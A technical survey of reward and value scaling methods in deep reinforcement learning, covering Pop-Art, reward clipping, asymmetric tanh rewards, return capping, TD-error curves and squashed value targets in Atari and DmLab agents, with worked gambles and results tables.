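Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this to the agents' short planning horizon. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so at about 15 decisions per second, a reward 20 seconds away counts for only 5% of its value. Since they shared this horizon, it can't explain the difference by itself. The argument must be that a short horizon does more harm when the agent learns from unclipped rewards. The mothership offers a large reward soon, while the points lost by giving up a safer way of scoring come too late to matter. The clipped agent avoids this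 mistake only because clipping makes the mothership worth no more than any other target.

Two later experiments on the same 57 games give little support to the idea that short horizons are the main reason true rewards sometimes lead to lower scores. If they were, agents that plan further ahead should do better with true rewards than with clipped ones. In the comparison by Hessel and colleagues, the agent's learned horizon grew from the usual 100 steps to nearly 1,000 or more in games such as Bank Heist and Robotank, but clipping still beat Pop-Art overall. In *Return-based Scaling* (2021), Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues used a fixed discount factor of 0.997, under which a reward 20 seconds away keeps about 40% of its value. They also found clipping best in aggregate among the methods they tried on a standard agent.

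These are averages over many games, and neither experiment varied the horizon alone in Time Pilot. The explanation may be right for that game, but it doesn't account for clipping's general success. The Ms. Pac-Man result doesn't always hold either. Schaul and colleagues found that their agents could get a higher total score in that game by pursuing clipped rewards.

### When later rewards drown out earlier ones

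Another explanation for some of Pop-Art's losses concerns learning in tasks whose rewards grow as the agent advances, which Dann and Thangarajah (2021) studied in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*. They built Ponglantis, a game that starts as Pong and switches to the game Atlantis once the player scores ten points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times as large.

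Their Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase, probably because σ jumps when the agent first reaches Atlantis. The algorithm then divides everything, including the errors from Pong, by the new σ. The differences between good and bad play in Pong become too small to learn from, so the agent forgets how to reach Atlantis. Making the Atlantis rewards ten times smaller didn't help, but making them a hundred times smaller did. The agent also improved steadily when the two phases came in the opposite order, which suggests that the growth of the rewards is more of a problem than their variety.

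Dann and Thangarajah's method, Spectral DQN, also learns from unclipped rewards. It splits each reward into several bounded parts, some of which respond only to large rewards, and balances the errors across them. It clearly outscored Pop-Art in Video Pinball and Chopper Command, two of the games in which van Hasselt and colleagues' Pop-Art agent had scored far below the agent trained with clipping. Both methods optimize the true score, so the change of objective can't be the only cause of Pop-Art's poor results there. In Video Pinball, a plausible cause is that the learning signal from early rewards fades as a bonus multiplier makes later rewards larger.

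The two explanations overlap. As Dann and Thangarajah point out, an agent that could learn reliably without discounting would learn from the start that success in Pong leads to the large rewards in Atlantis. But the agent in Time Pilot had learned to destroy the mothership, which looks more like competent pursuit of points available soon than like forgetting, so the horizon explains that case better.

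### One network for many games

The agents described so far each learned a single game. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network to play all 57 Atari games without giving its policy the identity of the game. They used IMPALA, a DeepMind system in which many copies of the agent gather experience and a central learner updates the shared network.

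Their version keeps a separate mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each game i. The value function has one output per game, and the learner uses the output that belongs to the game at hand. The policy is the same for all the games. For both the policy and the value function, the update uses

(return − μᵢ)/σᵢ − nᵢ(s),

which equals the raw advantage divided by σᵢ. A typical advantage in one game thus moves the shared network about as much as a typical advantage in any other.

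The table shows median scores for Atari and mean scores for DmLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in the three-dimensional environments of DeepMind Lab. A score of 100% is human performance, and each DmLab-30 task's score is capped at that level. Random starts begin each test episode with a random number of idle steps, and human starts begin from positions that human players reached.

| Benchmark | IMPALA | IMPALA with Pop-Art |
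|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards, random starts | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, clipped rewards, human starts | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Atari, raw rewards, random starts | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Atari, raw rewards, human starts | 1.0% | 93.7% |
| DmLab-30, training tasks | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DmLab-30, test tasks | 58.4% | 72.8% |

With raw rewards, ordinary IMPALA learned nothing in at least half of the Atari games, while the Pop-Art version did almost as well as it did with clipped rewards. The Pop-Art version also gives each game its own value output, which slightly enlarges the network, so Hessel, Soyer and colleagues trained a control agent with separate outputs but no normalization. This agent did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, which leaves normalization as the cause of the improvement.

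Pop-Art also helped a great deal when rewards were already clipped. Clipping limits the size of each reward, but a game that gives a reward every second still has much larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute, and returns grow as the agent improves. Pop-Art adjusts for both. The DmLab-30 results don't test Pop-Art on raw rewards either, because the rewards passed through a saturating curve before the agents received them.

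### Normalization as a choice of weights

Normalizing each game's returns separately stops high-scoring games from dominating training by making each of their points count for less. Suppose two games share a network, and their returns have standard deviations of 1,000 and 10 points. A change to the shared weights would gain 10 points in the first game and lose 5 in the second. On raw returns this is a net gain of 5, so training moves the weights toward the change. After dividing by the standard deviations, the gain is 0.01 and the loss is 0.5, so training moves the weights away from it.

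If Jᵢ is the average return in game i, training on raw rewards pushes the shared policy to increase the sum of the Jᵢ, while normalizing each game separately pushes it to increase the sum of Jᵢ/σᵢ. In a single game, dividing by σ doesn't change which policy is best unless the objective has a second term, such as an entropy bonus. Across several games, dividing by different σᵢ can change which policy is best if the games compete for the network's limited capacity. If one network could play every game perfectly, the choice of σᵢ would not affect which policy is best.

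The weights also change during training, because a game automatically gets less weight per point when its returns begin to vary more widely. In the experiment with raw rewards, the statistics for Crazy Climber and Q*bert grew by several orders of magnitude as the agent improved. The mean for Crazy Climber exceeded 2,500, while the mean for Bowling never rose above 15.

Roughly equal weights suit this benchmark because a median of human-normalized scores also does not depend on how many points a game gives. They would be wrong if the points in every task measured the same thing, such as dollars earned. The raw sum would then be the right objective, and normalization would sacrifice large profits in one task for small improvements in another.

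### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues proposed a simpler method that doesn't need to rewrite the last layer. It divides each TD error by a number σ, where

σ² = variance of the rewards + variance of γ × average squared return.

The discount factor γ has a variance because the method treats it as 0 on the last step of an episode. If γ is otherwise close to 1 and episodes last T steps, its variance is roughly 1/T. For example, suppose episodes last 100 steps, the reward variance is 4 and the average squared return is 2,500. Then σ² is about 4 + 2,500/100 = 29, and the method divides the errors by σ, which is about 5.4.

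The second term covers cases that the variance of the rewards doesn't. For example, a reward of −1 on every step has no variance, but the returns can be large, and the agent has to learn how many steps remain. As in Pop-Art, the rewards and values keep their original units, so the objective for a single task doesn't change.

Pop-Art adapts its scale to recent targets, while return-based scaling uses statistics from all the experience so far and raises σ immediately if a new batch contains unusually large rewards. This difference mattered in Asterix, where the agent receives a huge penalty when the score resets. Pop-Art's scale jumped with each penalty and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling remained stable. Schaul and colleagues did not tune Pop-Art's settings, however, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

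They tested their method on a version of R2D2, with one billion frames and one run per game. It made no meaningful difference for an ordinary agent with one value function. They attribute this mainly to Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its usual size and so removes much of the difference in scale.

The result was very different for an agent with ten value functions in one network, five trained on clipped rewards and five on raw ones, each with a different discount factor. The agent chose among them according to which earned the highest real score. Without scaling, the value functions with the largest errors dominated the shared layers, and the agent did no better than one with a single value function. Adam could not solve this problem because it adjusts the total update to each weight, not each value function's share of that update. With return-based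 scaling, the agent did much better. Pop-Art came close to it on some measures but was far behind on the median.

Some of the improvement also came from clipping. Schaul and colleagues note that the agent could follow a policy trained on clipped rewards whenever that policy earned more real points.

### Use since 2025

Researchers still use Pop-Art for comparison, though many newer systems handle scale in other ways. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested agents in small environments with the rewards multiplied by various constants. With rewards 1,000 times as large, an A2C agent scored 0.002 on a scale where the best possible play scores 1, and the same agent with Pop-Art scored 0.996. With rewards 1,000 times smaller, both scored near zero. Pop-Art thus did not help with the smaller rewards, whereas in the nine-state chain of Hessel and colleagues it helped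 across several orders of magnitude.

Plain running normalization, which has no step to preserve earlier predictions, also remains common. *K-Score* (2026) notes that the running statistics lag behind when the policy, and therefore the distribution of returns, keeps changing. The paper proposes tracking the underlying learning signal with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

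Atari researchers began moving away from Pop-Art earlier. Dann and Thangarajah report that by 2020 leading agents, including DeepMind's Agent57, squashed their value estimates instead.

A recent alternative in multi-task learning is to treat value prediction as classification. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible values and is trained to match target probabilities. The error signal for each output is the difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1 however large the return is. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) finds that combining this method with much larger value networks stabilizes training on many tasks, and contrasts its approach with earlier work that normalized rewards or gradients. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) combines a similar loss with normalization by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. *MedGRPO* (2025)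 uses separate statistics for each task with a language model, normalizing rewards by dataset and task while training the model to interpret medical videos.

Dreamer 4, an agent that learns inside a simulation generated by its own neural network, equalizes tasks more strictly than Pop-Art does. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), its policy training uses only the sign of each advantage, which removes the need to normalize returns and gives all tasks equal weight. The drawback is that it ignores how large each advantage is. Pop-Art preserves the relative sizes within a task because it divides all the task's advantages by the same number, so an action that is ten times as advantageous as another still gets ten times the weight in the policy update.

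## Tanh-squashed rewards and capped returns: effects on risk-taking

Clipping at 1 treats gains and losses alike, but the saturating curve that DeepMind used for the DmLab-30 tasks does not. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, replaced each reward r with

0.3 × min(tanh r, 0) + 5 × max(tanh r, 0).

The function tanh(r) is close to r when r is small and levels off at 1 and −1. The first term applies only to losses and the second only to gains, so the result lies between −0.3 and 5.

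| Raw reward | −10 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed reward | −0.30 | −0.23 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 3.81 | 5.00 |

### Bets under the asymmetric curve

Suppose the agent can bet 1 point, winning 1 with probability p and losing 1 otherwise. The bet's expected transformed reward is positive if 5p > 0.3(1 − p), which is true for any p above about 5.7%. An agent that maximized its real score would bet only if p were above 50%. The size of the stake doesn't change either threshold, because tanh shrinks an equal win and loss by the same amount.

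The agent can accept much worse bets when the stakes are unequal. Since no loss counts for more than 0.3, the agent will risk 100 points to win 1 if its chance of winning is above about 7.3%. At 8%, it loses about 92 points per bet on average.

The agent is risk-averse when choosing between gains. After squashing, a reward of 10 is worth only 31% more than a reward of 1, so the agent prefers a sure 1 to a gamble on 10 unless the chance of winning is above about 76%. It is risk-seeking when choosing between losses, and prefers an even chance of losing 10 to a sure loss of 1.

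The curve can cause problems even when outcomes are not random. If a level lets the agent repeatedly gain 1 point and then lose 10, each cycle lowers the real score by 9 but adds about 3.5 to the transformed return. Under ordinary clipping, the cycle would add 0.

### Why DeepMind used it, and why V-MPO dropped it

Espeholt and colleagues call the curve "Optimistic Asymmetric Clipping" but don't explain the choice. In their paper on multi-task Pop-Art, Hessel and colleagues kept the curve and said that its purpose was exploration. (They print the formula with a minus sign in front of the 0.3, which would turn losses into gains. This is probably a misprint.)

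The curve probably works by keeping an inexperienced agent from giving up. Suppose a level contains good objects worth 1 and bad objects worth −1, with five bad objects for every good one. An agent that can't yet tell them apart loses an average of 4 points for every six objects it picks up, so it may learn to touch nothing and never learn the difference. Under the asymmetric curve, the same six objects are worth 3.81 − 5 × 0.23, or about 2.7, so the agent keeps collecting. Bad objects still have a negative value, so the agent also has a reason to learn to avoid them.

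The drawback is that the curve stays in place after the agent has learned to tell good objects from bad ones. Without discounting, even a skilled agent would walk through as many as 16 bad objects to reach a good one.

Espeholt and colleagues report one score that may reflect this problem. They trained a separate "expert" agent for each of the 30 tasks, using the same curve. On a task that requires carrying out random instructions, the expert scored −49.9, far below the −5.9 of random play. An agent that collects one reward for every ten equally large penalties would have a negative score but a positive transformed return. However, the expert may simply have failed to learn, and a single agent trained on all 30 tasks with the same curve scored 66.8 on this one.

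None of these papers compares training with and without the curve. Espeholt and colleagues used ordinary reward clipping, between −1 and 1, in their experiments on five individual tasks, but they used those experiments to compare algorithms, not reward transformations.

The closest thing to a test of the asymmetric scaling came a year later, when Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) introduced a new DeepMind algorithm for training policies in *V-MPO*. They left out the scaling, which they describe as an aid to exploration on some of the levels. Their agent still surpassed the earlier multi-task scores on DmLab-30 and matched R2D2 agents trained separately on each level. Kapturowski et al., in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, report that R2D2 had itself matched the state of the art on DmLab-30. High scores on these tasks therefore don't require the asymmetric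 curve. Whether it helped IMPALA remains unknown, because V-MPO also changed the learning algorithm.

### Capping the whole return

Limiting the total return has a very different effect from limiting each reward. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses a cap on the total return to make agents cautious. The agent maximizes the average of min(G, C), where G is the return of an episode and C is the cap. This is the same as minimizing the average shortfall below C, so the agent gains nothing by exceeding the cap, while every point below it counts in full.

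Their goal is to maximize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return of the worst episodes. With a risk level α of 5%, for example, CVaR is the average return of the worst 5% of episodes. The value at risk (VaR) is the return that separates those episodes from the rest.

Mead and colleagues prove that maximizing the capped return also maximizes CVaR if C equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR. The proof splits the episodes of any policy into two groups:

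1. The worst fraction α contributes at most α × CVaR to the average capped return, because capping can only lower a return.
2. The remaining episodes contribute at most (1 − α) × C, because none of them can count for more than C.

The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits. Its worst episodes all return C or less, so the cap doesn't change them, and its other episodes all return C or more, so each counts as exactly C. Any other policy with an equally high capped return must have an equally high CVaR, because the second limit is the same for every policy.

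The choice of cap matters. For example, an agent can take a sure 2, a sure 5, or an even chance of 11 or nothing. For α = 20%, the sure 5 has the best CVaR, and the cap given by the proof is 5. With a cap of 2, the agent can't distinguish the two sure options, and with a cap above 10, it takes the gamble. Any cap between 2 and 10 leads it to choose the sure 5, so the condition in the proof is sufficient but not always necessary.

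The right cap is unknown because it depends on the policy the agent is trying to find, so the algorithm estimates it during training. After each batch of episodes, it computes the VaR of the current policy and moves the cap, C, part of the way toward that value, but keeps C above a chosen minimum. Without that minimum, an unskilled agent could end up with a cap so low that nearly every episode counts the same, leaving it nothing to learn from. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, since it can't exceed the best possible CVaR, which can't exceed the correct cap. Mead and colleagues often start from a policy that does nothing and set the minimum slightly above its CVaR.

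The algorithm handles the cap like any other concave function of the return. It adds the running total to the state and rewards the agent at each step with the change in the capped total. With a cap of 5 and three rewards of 3, the running total goes 3, 6, 9 and the capped total goes 3, 5, 5, so the agent receives 3, 2 and 0. If it then loses 3 points, it receives 0 again, because its total of 6 is still above the cap. The agent can therefore play safe while its total is below the cap and ignore losses that leave its total above the cap.

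### Experiments with return capping

The usual way to train for CVaR is to learn only from the worst episodes and discard the rest. At α = 5%, this throws away 95% of the data, including episodes in which the agent did something right. Return capping keeps every episode. Mead and colleagues compared it with the standard method and with a stronger PPO-based version that also learns only from the worst episodes.

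In a betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything every time gives the highest average return but loses all the tokens in 74% of games. At α = 20%, the correct cap is a gain of 16 tokens, so doubling the tokens counts for as much as multiplying them by 64. Return capping achieved a higher CVaR than both alternatives. The standard method learned to bet nothing, which guarantees a CVaR of zero but passes up favorable bets.

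The second environment is a road network in which a car has to reach a goal. The penalty for driving a stretch of highway is 6.4 on average but sometimes 18, while the penalty for a lane is 7.3 on average and never more than 8. At α = 5%, return capping and the PPO version did about equally well in the main comparison, which leaves out two of the PPO version's eight runs that never learned to reach the goal. An appendix includes those two runs.

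Return capping showed its clearest advantage in a maze where the shortest path passes a guard. The guard is present 20% of the time and, when present, imposes an average penalty of 32. All six runs with return capping learned the longer, safe route. Of the six runs with the PPO version, two learned the safe route, one learned the risky route and three never reached the goal. The standard method never reached the goal. In a simpler maze with a grid of positions, the PPO version learned the safe route but needed about twice as much experience as return capping.

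In the mazes, setting the minimum cap at the theoretically correct value gave poor results because the agent settled on the short path before it discovered the safe one. A lower minimum worked better, probably because extra steps didn't reduce the agent's capped return while its actual return was above the cap, so it was free to explore.

The opposite happened in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Mead and colleagues added a random bonus for landing on the right, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. At α = 20%, the cautious choice is to land on the left. The do-nothing minimum didn't reliably produce the best policy. A higher minimum worked well, but to find it they first had to train an ordinary agent for 400,000 steps. The theorem identifies the right objective, but the cap that makes learning easiest varies with the task.

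### Transforming the TD error

A third option is to leave the rewards and returns alone and apply a curve to the TD error. Ordinary Q-learning learns a value for each action in each state, and it changes each estimate in proportion to the TD error. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) studies a version that replaces the TD error in this update with u(TD error), where u is an increasing function.

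The estimate m stops drifting when the updates cancel on average. If X is the random target and u(0) = 0, this happens when

average of u(X − m) = 0.

If u is linear, m is the mean of X. Otherwise, m is a certainty equivalent that depends on the shape of u. For u(x) = 1 − exp(−αx), where α now sets the degree of risk aversion, m is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility.

A simpler choice is to multiply positive errors by 0.5 and negative errors by 1.5. For an even chance of 11 or nothing, the updates cancel on average when the learned value m satisfies 0.5 × (11 − m) = 1.5 × m, so m = 2.75. The gamble's average payoff is 5.5, but the agent values it at half that and prefers a sure 5. It behaves as if the 11 had a 25% chance instead of 50%. Shen and colleagues describe this as a distortion of probabilities as well as rewards.

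This risk aversion, unlike the square-root agent's, doesn't depend on how much the agent has already collected. Adding 100 to every outcome adds exactly 100 to m.

The discount for risk depends on when the uncertainty resolves. Suppose the agent wins 16 points with probability one quarter. If a single step decides the outcome, the same weights give a value of 1.6, compared with an average of 4. If the agent has to win two coin tosses in a row, the value before the first toss is only 1, because the algorithm applies the discount for risk at each step. These values ignore the ordinary discount for delay.

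Shen and colleagues also tested whether the method describes human choices. Thirty people played an investment game in which they invested 0 to 3 euros in a stock, and each choice influenced which market they faced next. The researchers fitted three models to each person's decisions: ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with a curve applied to the rewards, and Q-learning with a curve applied to the TD errors. They compared the models using a score that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The model with curved rewards scored 23 lower than ordinary Q-learning, and the model with curved TD errors scored 500 lower.

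For most participants, the fitted curve flattened for large errors, meaning that they reacted less than proportionally to big surprises, whether good or bad. The placement of the curve mattered far more than its presence, at least in this one small game.

### What clipped TD errors do to rare outcomes

Clipping TD errors at 1, as the 2015 version of DQN does, is an extreme case of such a curve. It prevents one surprising target from causing a huge update, but it also changes the value the agent learns.

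Consider an action that gives 100 points with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so its average is 1. Suppose the estimate m is between 0 and 1. When the agent wins, the error is 100 − m, which clipping reduces to 1. When it doesn't win, the error is −m, which clipping leaves alone. The updates cancel when

0.01 × 1 = 0.99 × m,

which gives m ≈ 0.0101, about a hundredth of the true average. As with clipped rewards, the size of the prize no longer matters.

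By the same calculation, the agent values a 1% chance of losing 100 at about −0.01 instead of −1. It would accept that risk to avoid a sure loss of 0.1. It values a 99% chance of winning 100 at 99.99, although the average is 99. In each case the estimate moves toward the median, the middle outcome when all outcomes are in order, and the rare outcome has little effect on it. Ordinary updates minimize the average squared error, which leads to the mean, while updates that ignore the size of the error lead to the median.

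At exactly 50%, any estimate from 1 to 99 produces clipped updates of +1 and −1 equally often, so there is no unique answer and the estimate can wander anywhere in that range. Shen and colleagues rule out such cases in their convergence proof by requiring u to have a positive slope everywhere, whereas clipping has zero slope beyond the limit.

The effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If the possible targets all lie within 1 of the estimate, the errors are never clipped and the agent learns the true average. DQN also clips rewards, which makes large errors less common, but a target includes the value of the next state, which can be much greater than 1. If an action has a 1% chance of leading to a state worth 50 and otherwise leads to one worth 0, DQN will still undervalue it.

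In van Hasselt and colleagues' comparison of clipping and Pop-Art, only the agent with clipped rewards also had clipped errors, so some of the differences in play could come from clipping the errors rather than the rewards.

### The same gambles under each change

The table gives the certainty equivalents of three gambles for an agent that starts with no points and makes a single choice.

| Change | 1% chance of gaining 100 | 1% chance of losing 100 | Even chance of gaining or losing 10 |
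|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Each reward clipped at ±1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| IMPALA's asymmetric tanh | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| Return capped at 5 | 0.05 | −1 | −2.5 |
| TD errors × 0.5 if positive, × 1.5 if negative | 0.34 | −2.9 | −5 |
| TD errors clipped at ±1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | Anything from −9 to 9 |

Every change makes the agent undervalue the rare prize, but the changes differ sharply in how they affect its response to the rare loss. Limits that apply in both directions, whether to rewards or to TD errors, make the agent almost ignore a small chance of disaster. IMPALA's curve also makes the agent seek out even bets, which it would choose over a sure half point. A cap on the return limits only gains, so the agent is averse to gambles that cross the cap and neutral about those that stay below it. Weighting negative errors more heavily makes the agent risk-averse in all three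 cases.

The protection from a return cap also depends on the running total. An agent already 100 points above its cap would be indifferent to losing 100 points, while the agent with asymmetric error weights would still value the 1% risk at −2.9.

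## Squashing value estimates instead of rewards

Curves applied to rewards or to the whole return change what the agent tries to achieve. Pohlen and colleagues wanted to keep the numbers small without changing the goal, so they left the rewards alone and squashed the value estimates. The network learns a compressed version of each value, and the agent expands it again before adding any reward to it. The curve they chose is

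h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

| Return in points | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squashed return | 0.42 | 2.4 | 10 | 41 | 199 |

The function gives a loss the same value as an equal gain, but negative. The square root does most of the compressing. The 0.01z term keeps the curve from flattening out, so very large returns remain distinguishable and the agent can reliably undo the squashing.

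### One update, and why the best policy survives

When an action gives a reward r and leads to a new state, the algorithm does three things:

1. It takes the highest squashed estimate among the actions in the new state and converts it back to points with the inverse function h⁻¹.
2. It multiplies the result by γ and adds r, which gives the ordinary target in points.
3. It squashes this target with h and moves the network's output toward it.

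Suppose the mining robot's nugget is worth 400 instead of 4. Inside the left tunnel, the correct output is h(400), or about 23.0. To update the left tunnel's value at the fork, the algorithm converts 23.0 back to 400, discounts it to 360 and adds the reward of 0. It then squashes the result to get the new target, h(360) = 21.6. The right tunnel, worth 2.71 points, has a squashed value of 0.95. The left tunnel still has the higher value, and the network never has to output a number as large as 360.

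The proof that this works in deterministic environments is short. Let Q* be the true value of an action when the agent plays as well as possible afterward. It equals the average of r + γ × (best Q* in the next state). Applying h to both sides gives

h(Q*) = h(average of [r + γ × best next Q*])

= average of h(r + γ × best next Q*).

The last line is the average target when the network already outputs the squashed true values. If the equation holds, the updates don't change those values. Since h is increasing, the action with the highest squashed value is also the best action.

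The second equality can fail because it moves h inside the average. It holds if only one outcome is possible or if h is a straight line. Otherwise, the average of the squashed outcomes generally differs from the squashed average. Pohlen and colleagues say in their proof that moving h inside the average requires a deterministic environment.

Learning in such an environment also converges to the right values from any starting point. Each h⁻¹ cancels the h from the previous update, so any number of squashed updates gives the same result as that many ordinary updates followed by one squashing.

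### Gambles under the squashed target

Suppose an action gives 99 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The squashed outcomes are 9.99 and 0, and their average of 4.995 converts back to 31.3 points, although the gamble averages 49.5. A certain 40 points has a squashed value of 5.80, so the agent chooses the 40 points.

The preference reverses for losses. A sure loss of 40 has a squashed value of −5.80, while a 50% chance of losing 99 has an average squashed value of −4.995. The agent therefore chooses the gamble and loses 49.5 points on average instead of 40.

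This is the same pattern as under clipping, but milder, because the size of a gain or loss still matters. The agent will still accept some bets that lose points on average. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 20 loses 1.1 points on average, but its average squashed value is slightly above 0.

The strength of the effect depends on the size of the stakes.

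| Prize, won half the time | Average | Value to the agent | Value as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 92% |
| 99 | 49.5 | 31.3 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,847 | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 481,000 | 96% |

The curve is nearly straight for small prizes and for very large ones, where the linear term 0.01z dominates, so the agent is most risk-averse for prizes in between.

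The agent's caution also depends on future rewards. If 1,000 further points are certain to follow whichever option the agent picks, then, ignoring discounting, it compares a sure 1,040 with an even chance of 1,099 or 1,000. The curve bends very little over that range, so the gamble adds 49.1 points to the agent's estimate, more than the sure 40, and the agent takes it. If the agent had already collected the 1,000 points, it would still choose the sure 40, because past rewards don't enter the target. An agent that maximizes a concave function of its total return takes both past and future rewards into account.

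Randomness also weakens the guarantee that learning converges. Pohlen and colleagues proved convergence for any γ below 1 divided by the product of the steepest slopes of h and h⁻¹. Those slopes are 0.51 and 100, so the guarantee covers only γ below about 0.02. Their agent used 0.999, which they acknowledge is above the limit.

However, the limit is far stricter than many games require. If no reward is negative, the slope of h implies that each full round of updates shrinks the largest error in the squashed estimates to at most √γ times its previous size. Learning then converges for any γ below 1, although under randomness it converges to the biased values. The argument fails with large penalties, which can push a target back to the steep part of the curve near 0 and magnify an error.

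### Other non-linear Bellman equations

A Bellman equation defines the value of a state through the reward and the value of the next state. In *General non-linear Bellman equations*, van Hasselt and colleagues treat the squashed target as one member of a large family in which both quantities can pass through curves. They describe its output as roughly a squashed estimate of the expected return, and don't work out how it treats gambles. But they do show a reversal of preferences for a related rule, which leaves the reward alone and applies a curve to the next state's value v. For positive values, the rule is

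r + (v + 1)^γ − 1,

where γ is an exponent instead of a multiplier.

In the paper's example, one action always leads to a state worth 1. The other leads to a state worth 2/p with probability p and otherwise ends the episode, so it is worth 2 on average. With γ = 0.5, the first action gets a value of 0.41. The second gets 0.62 if p is 50%, but only 0.13 if p is 1%. When p is below about 15%, the agent turns down the gamble even though it is worth more on average. The paper says in one sentence that this reversal happens at large p and in another that it happens at small p, but the values above show that it happens at small p. Since the curve is symmetric, the same agent would be risk-seeking about losses.

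The family can also change how an agent treats delay. People may prefer $1 now to $2 in a week, yet prefer $2 in 20 weeks to $1 in 19. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, fits such choices, while ordinary discounting does not. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, when an episode has a single reward at its end, passing rewards through an exponential curve makes an ordinary discounting agent wait exactly when a hyperbolic one would. But the theorem covers only choices between a later reward and one fixed immediate reward. The agent still can't reproduce the reversal in the dollar example, because delaying both options by 19 weeks multiplies both transformed rewards by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

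### Results in Atari

Pohlen and colleagues tested their agent on the 42 Atari games for which they had recordings of an expert player. Using the same settings for every game, the agent beat an average human in 39 games, or 40 with a larger network. The larger version also beat the expert's best score in 34 games. Its median score was 702% of the human level, compared with 421% for Ape-X DQN and 231% for Rainbow, both of which clip rewards.

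The agent with the standard network had a median of 339%, below that of Ape-X DQN, and did at least as well as Ape-X DQN in 15 games, but it rarely failed completely. It also used the demonstrations, a longer planning horizon and an extra training term to keep that horizon stable, so these scores don't isolate the effect of squashing.

In an experiment on six games, Pohlen and colleagues removed the squashing and trained on raw values. Learning remained stable, but scores were significantly worse. Pop-Art also did worse than squashing, in shorter runs of 40 hours. Neither test compared squashing with clipping.

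De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018) made that comparison in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained A3C, an agent that learns a policy and a value function in many parallel copies of a game, with clipped rewards in one condition and with raw rewards and squashed values in the other. The table gives the average final score over four runs, ± the standard deviation.

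| Game | Clipped rewards | Squashed values |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,398 ± 1,072 | 7,346 ± 1,259 |
| Breakout | 400 ± 8 | 391 ± 60 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,980 ± 231 | 2,071 ± 406 |
| Name This Game | 5,776 ± 435 | 7,276 ± 799 |
| Pong | 19.8 ± 0.7 | 19.8 ± 0.2 |
| Space Invaders | 806 ± 123 | 948 ± 71 |

De la Cruz and colleagues judge that squashing did better in five of the six games, but with four runs each, only Name This Game and Space Invaders show much of a difference. In Pong, squashing slowed learning and lowered the total score over all of training by 24%. Clipping leaves Pong's rewards unchanged, while h shrinks them to about 0.42 and −0.42.

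There is also some doubt about what they tested. Their printed formula squashes each step of a multi-step target separately and adds up the results, which differs from the calculation in Pohlen and colleagues' paper, though this may be a misprint. At most, the experiment suggests that squashing can replace clipping in a few games without much loss.

### R2D2, MuZero and Agent57

Squashed values soon became standard in DeepMind's largest Atari agents. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. It builds on R2D2, which had already used squashed targets. MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, uses the same curve with 0.001 in place of 0.01 (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). The table shows scores that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report,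 as percentages of the human benchmark.

| | R2D2 | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human level | 52 | 51 | 57 |
| Median score | 1,936% | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| 5th percentile | 50% | 0.03% | 117% |

All three agents reached these scores with squashed values, so the method allows excellent play in most games. Their scores differ because of other features. Agent57, for example, adjusts its planning horizon and exploration to each game.

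Agent57 and MuZero both have this bias under randomness. The equation in Agent57's theoretical appendix puts the average over next states inside h, which would remove the bias because the squashed true values would satisfy the equation even in a random environment. But the training procedure can't compute that average. It squashes the target from each sampled sequence of play and minimizes the squared error, so the estimates move toward the average of the squashed targets.

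MuZero's network estimates value by giving probabilities for the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300, which represent squashed values. The agent averages these numbers and then converts the result to points. For an even chance of 99 points or nothing, the squashed average is about 4.55, which converts to 29.5 points. Converting each number to points before averaging would give about 49.5, the true average, because the probabilities cover both outcomes. The top number, 300, corresponds to about 58,700 points, so the network can't represent any larger value.

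Agent57 also uses two networks, one to estimate the game's own rewards and another to estimate a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It chooses actions by adding the networks' squashed outputs, with a weight on the bonus. This gives large game rewards less influence than adding unsquashed values would. However, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that unsquashing the values before adding them made little difference to performance.

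### When rewards grow during play

Squashing reduces the gap between small and large values but doesn't remove it. In Ponglantis, which switches from Pong to the much higher-scoring Atlantis, Dann and Thangarajah found that a DQN agent with squashed values eventually made some progress in Atlantis, while Pop-Art made none. The DQN agent did much better when they divided the Atlantis rewards by ten, which suggests that it can handle a jump in rewards of about a hundredfold.

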